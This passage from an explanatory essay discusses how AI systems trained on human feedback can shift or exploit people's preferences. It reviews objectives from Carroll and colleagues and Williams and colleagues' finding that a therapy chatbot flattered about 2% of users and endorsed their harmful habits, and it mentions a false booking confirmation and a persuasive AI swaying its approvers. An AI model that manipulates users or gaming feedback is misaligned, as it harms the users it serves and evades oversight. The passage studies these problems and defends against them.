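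Limiting preference change directly addresses Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which try to do this, and find a flaw in each. Four of the eight illustrate the difficulty.

| What the agent maximises | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The score by the person's initial preferences | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one |
| The score by the person's final preferences | It rewards any change that makes the person easier to please |
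| The score at each step, without altering how preferences would have developed anyway | It often permits only doing nothing |
| A result at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person could come to hold | It permits only doing nothing for both Bob and Diana |

A strict limit would also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job. It would miss much of what Williams and colleagues found, because the users in the therapy chats already wanted approval for their habits, and the model exploited that wish without having to change it. The false booking confirmation did change a belief, but a limit broad enough to cover beliefs might also stop an assistant from telling people anything new.

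An agent could instead treat its objective as uncertain. It would take a thumbs up as weak evidence that a reply helped, and would ask or hold back when the possible interpretations disagree. This could prevent some of the harm in the therapy chats, where a high rating might mean either good advice or welcome flattery. It wouldn't resolve the conflict between Bob's two sets of preferences, because Carroll and colleagues assume the agent already knows both exactly. Asking Bob wouldn't resolve it either if the agent had already changed what he would answer.

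Asking people to approve a simplified rule is the strongest safeguard when the rule replaces the neural network. People could approve the flower game's one-line formula and then check that each offer follows it. They would probably notice a rule that taxed the poor more heavily, though a majority might approve one that harmed a minority. The safeguard is much weaker if the network remains in use and people approve only a summary of its behaviour. "Gives sound advice" would correctly describe the therapy model for 98% of users, but would hide how it treats the other 2%. A persuasive AI could also influence the people whose approval it needs.

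Williams and colleagues recommend looking for the other 2% by inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, because general tests may not include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Usually only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor would need access to them.
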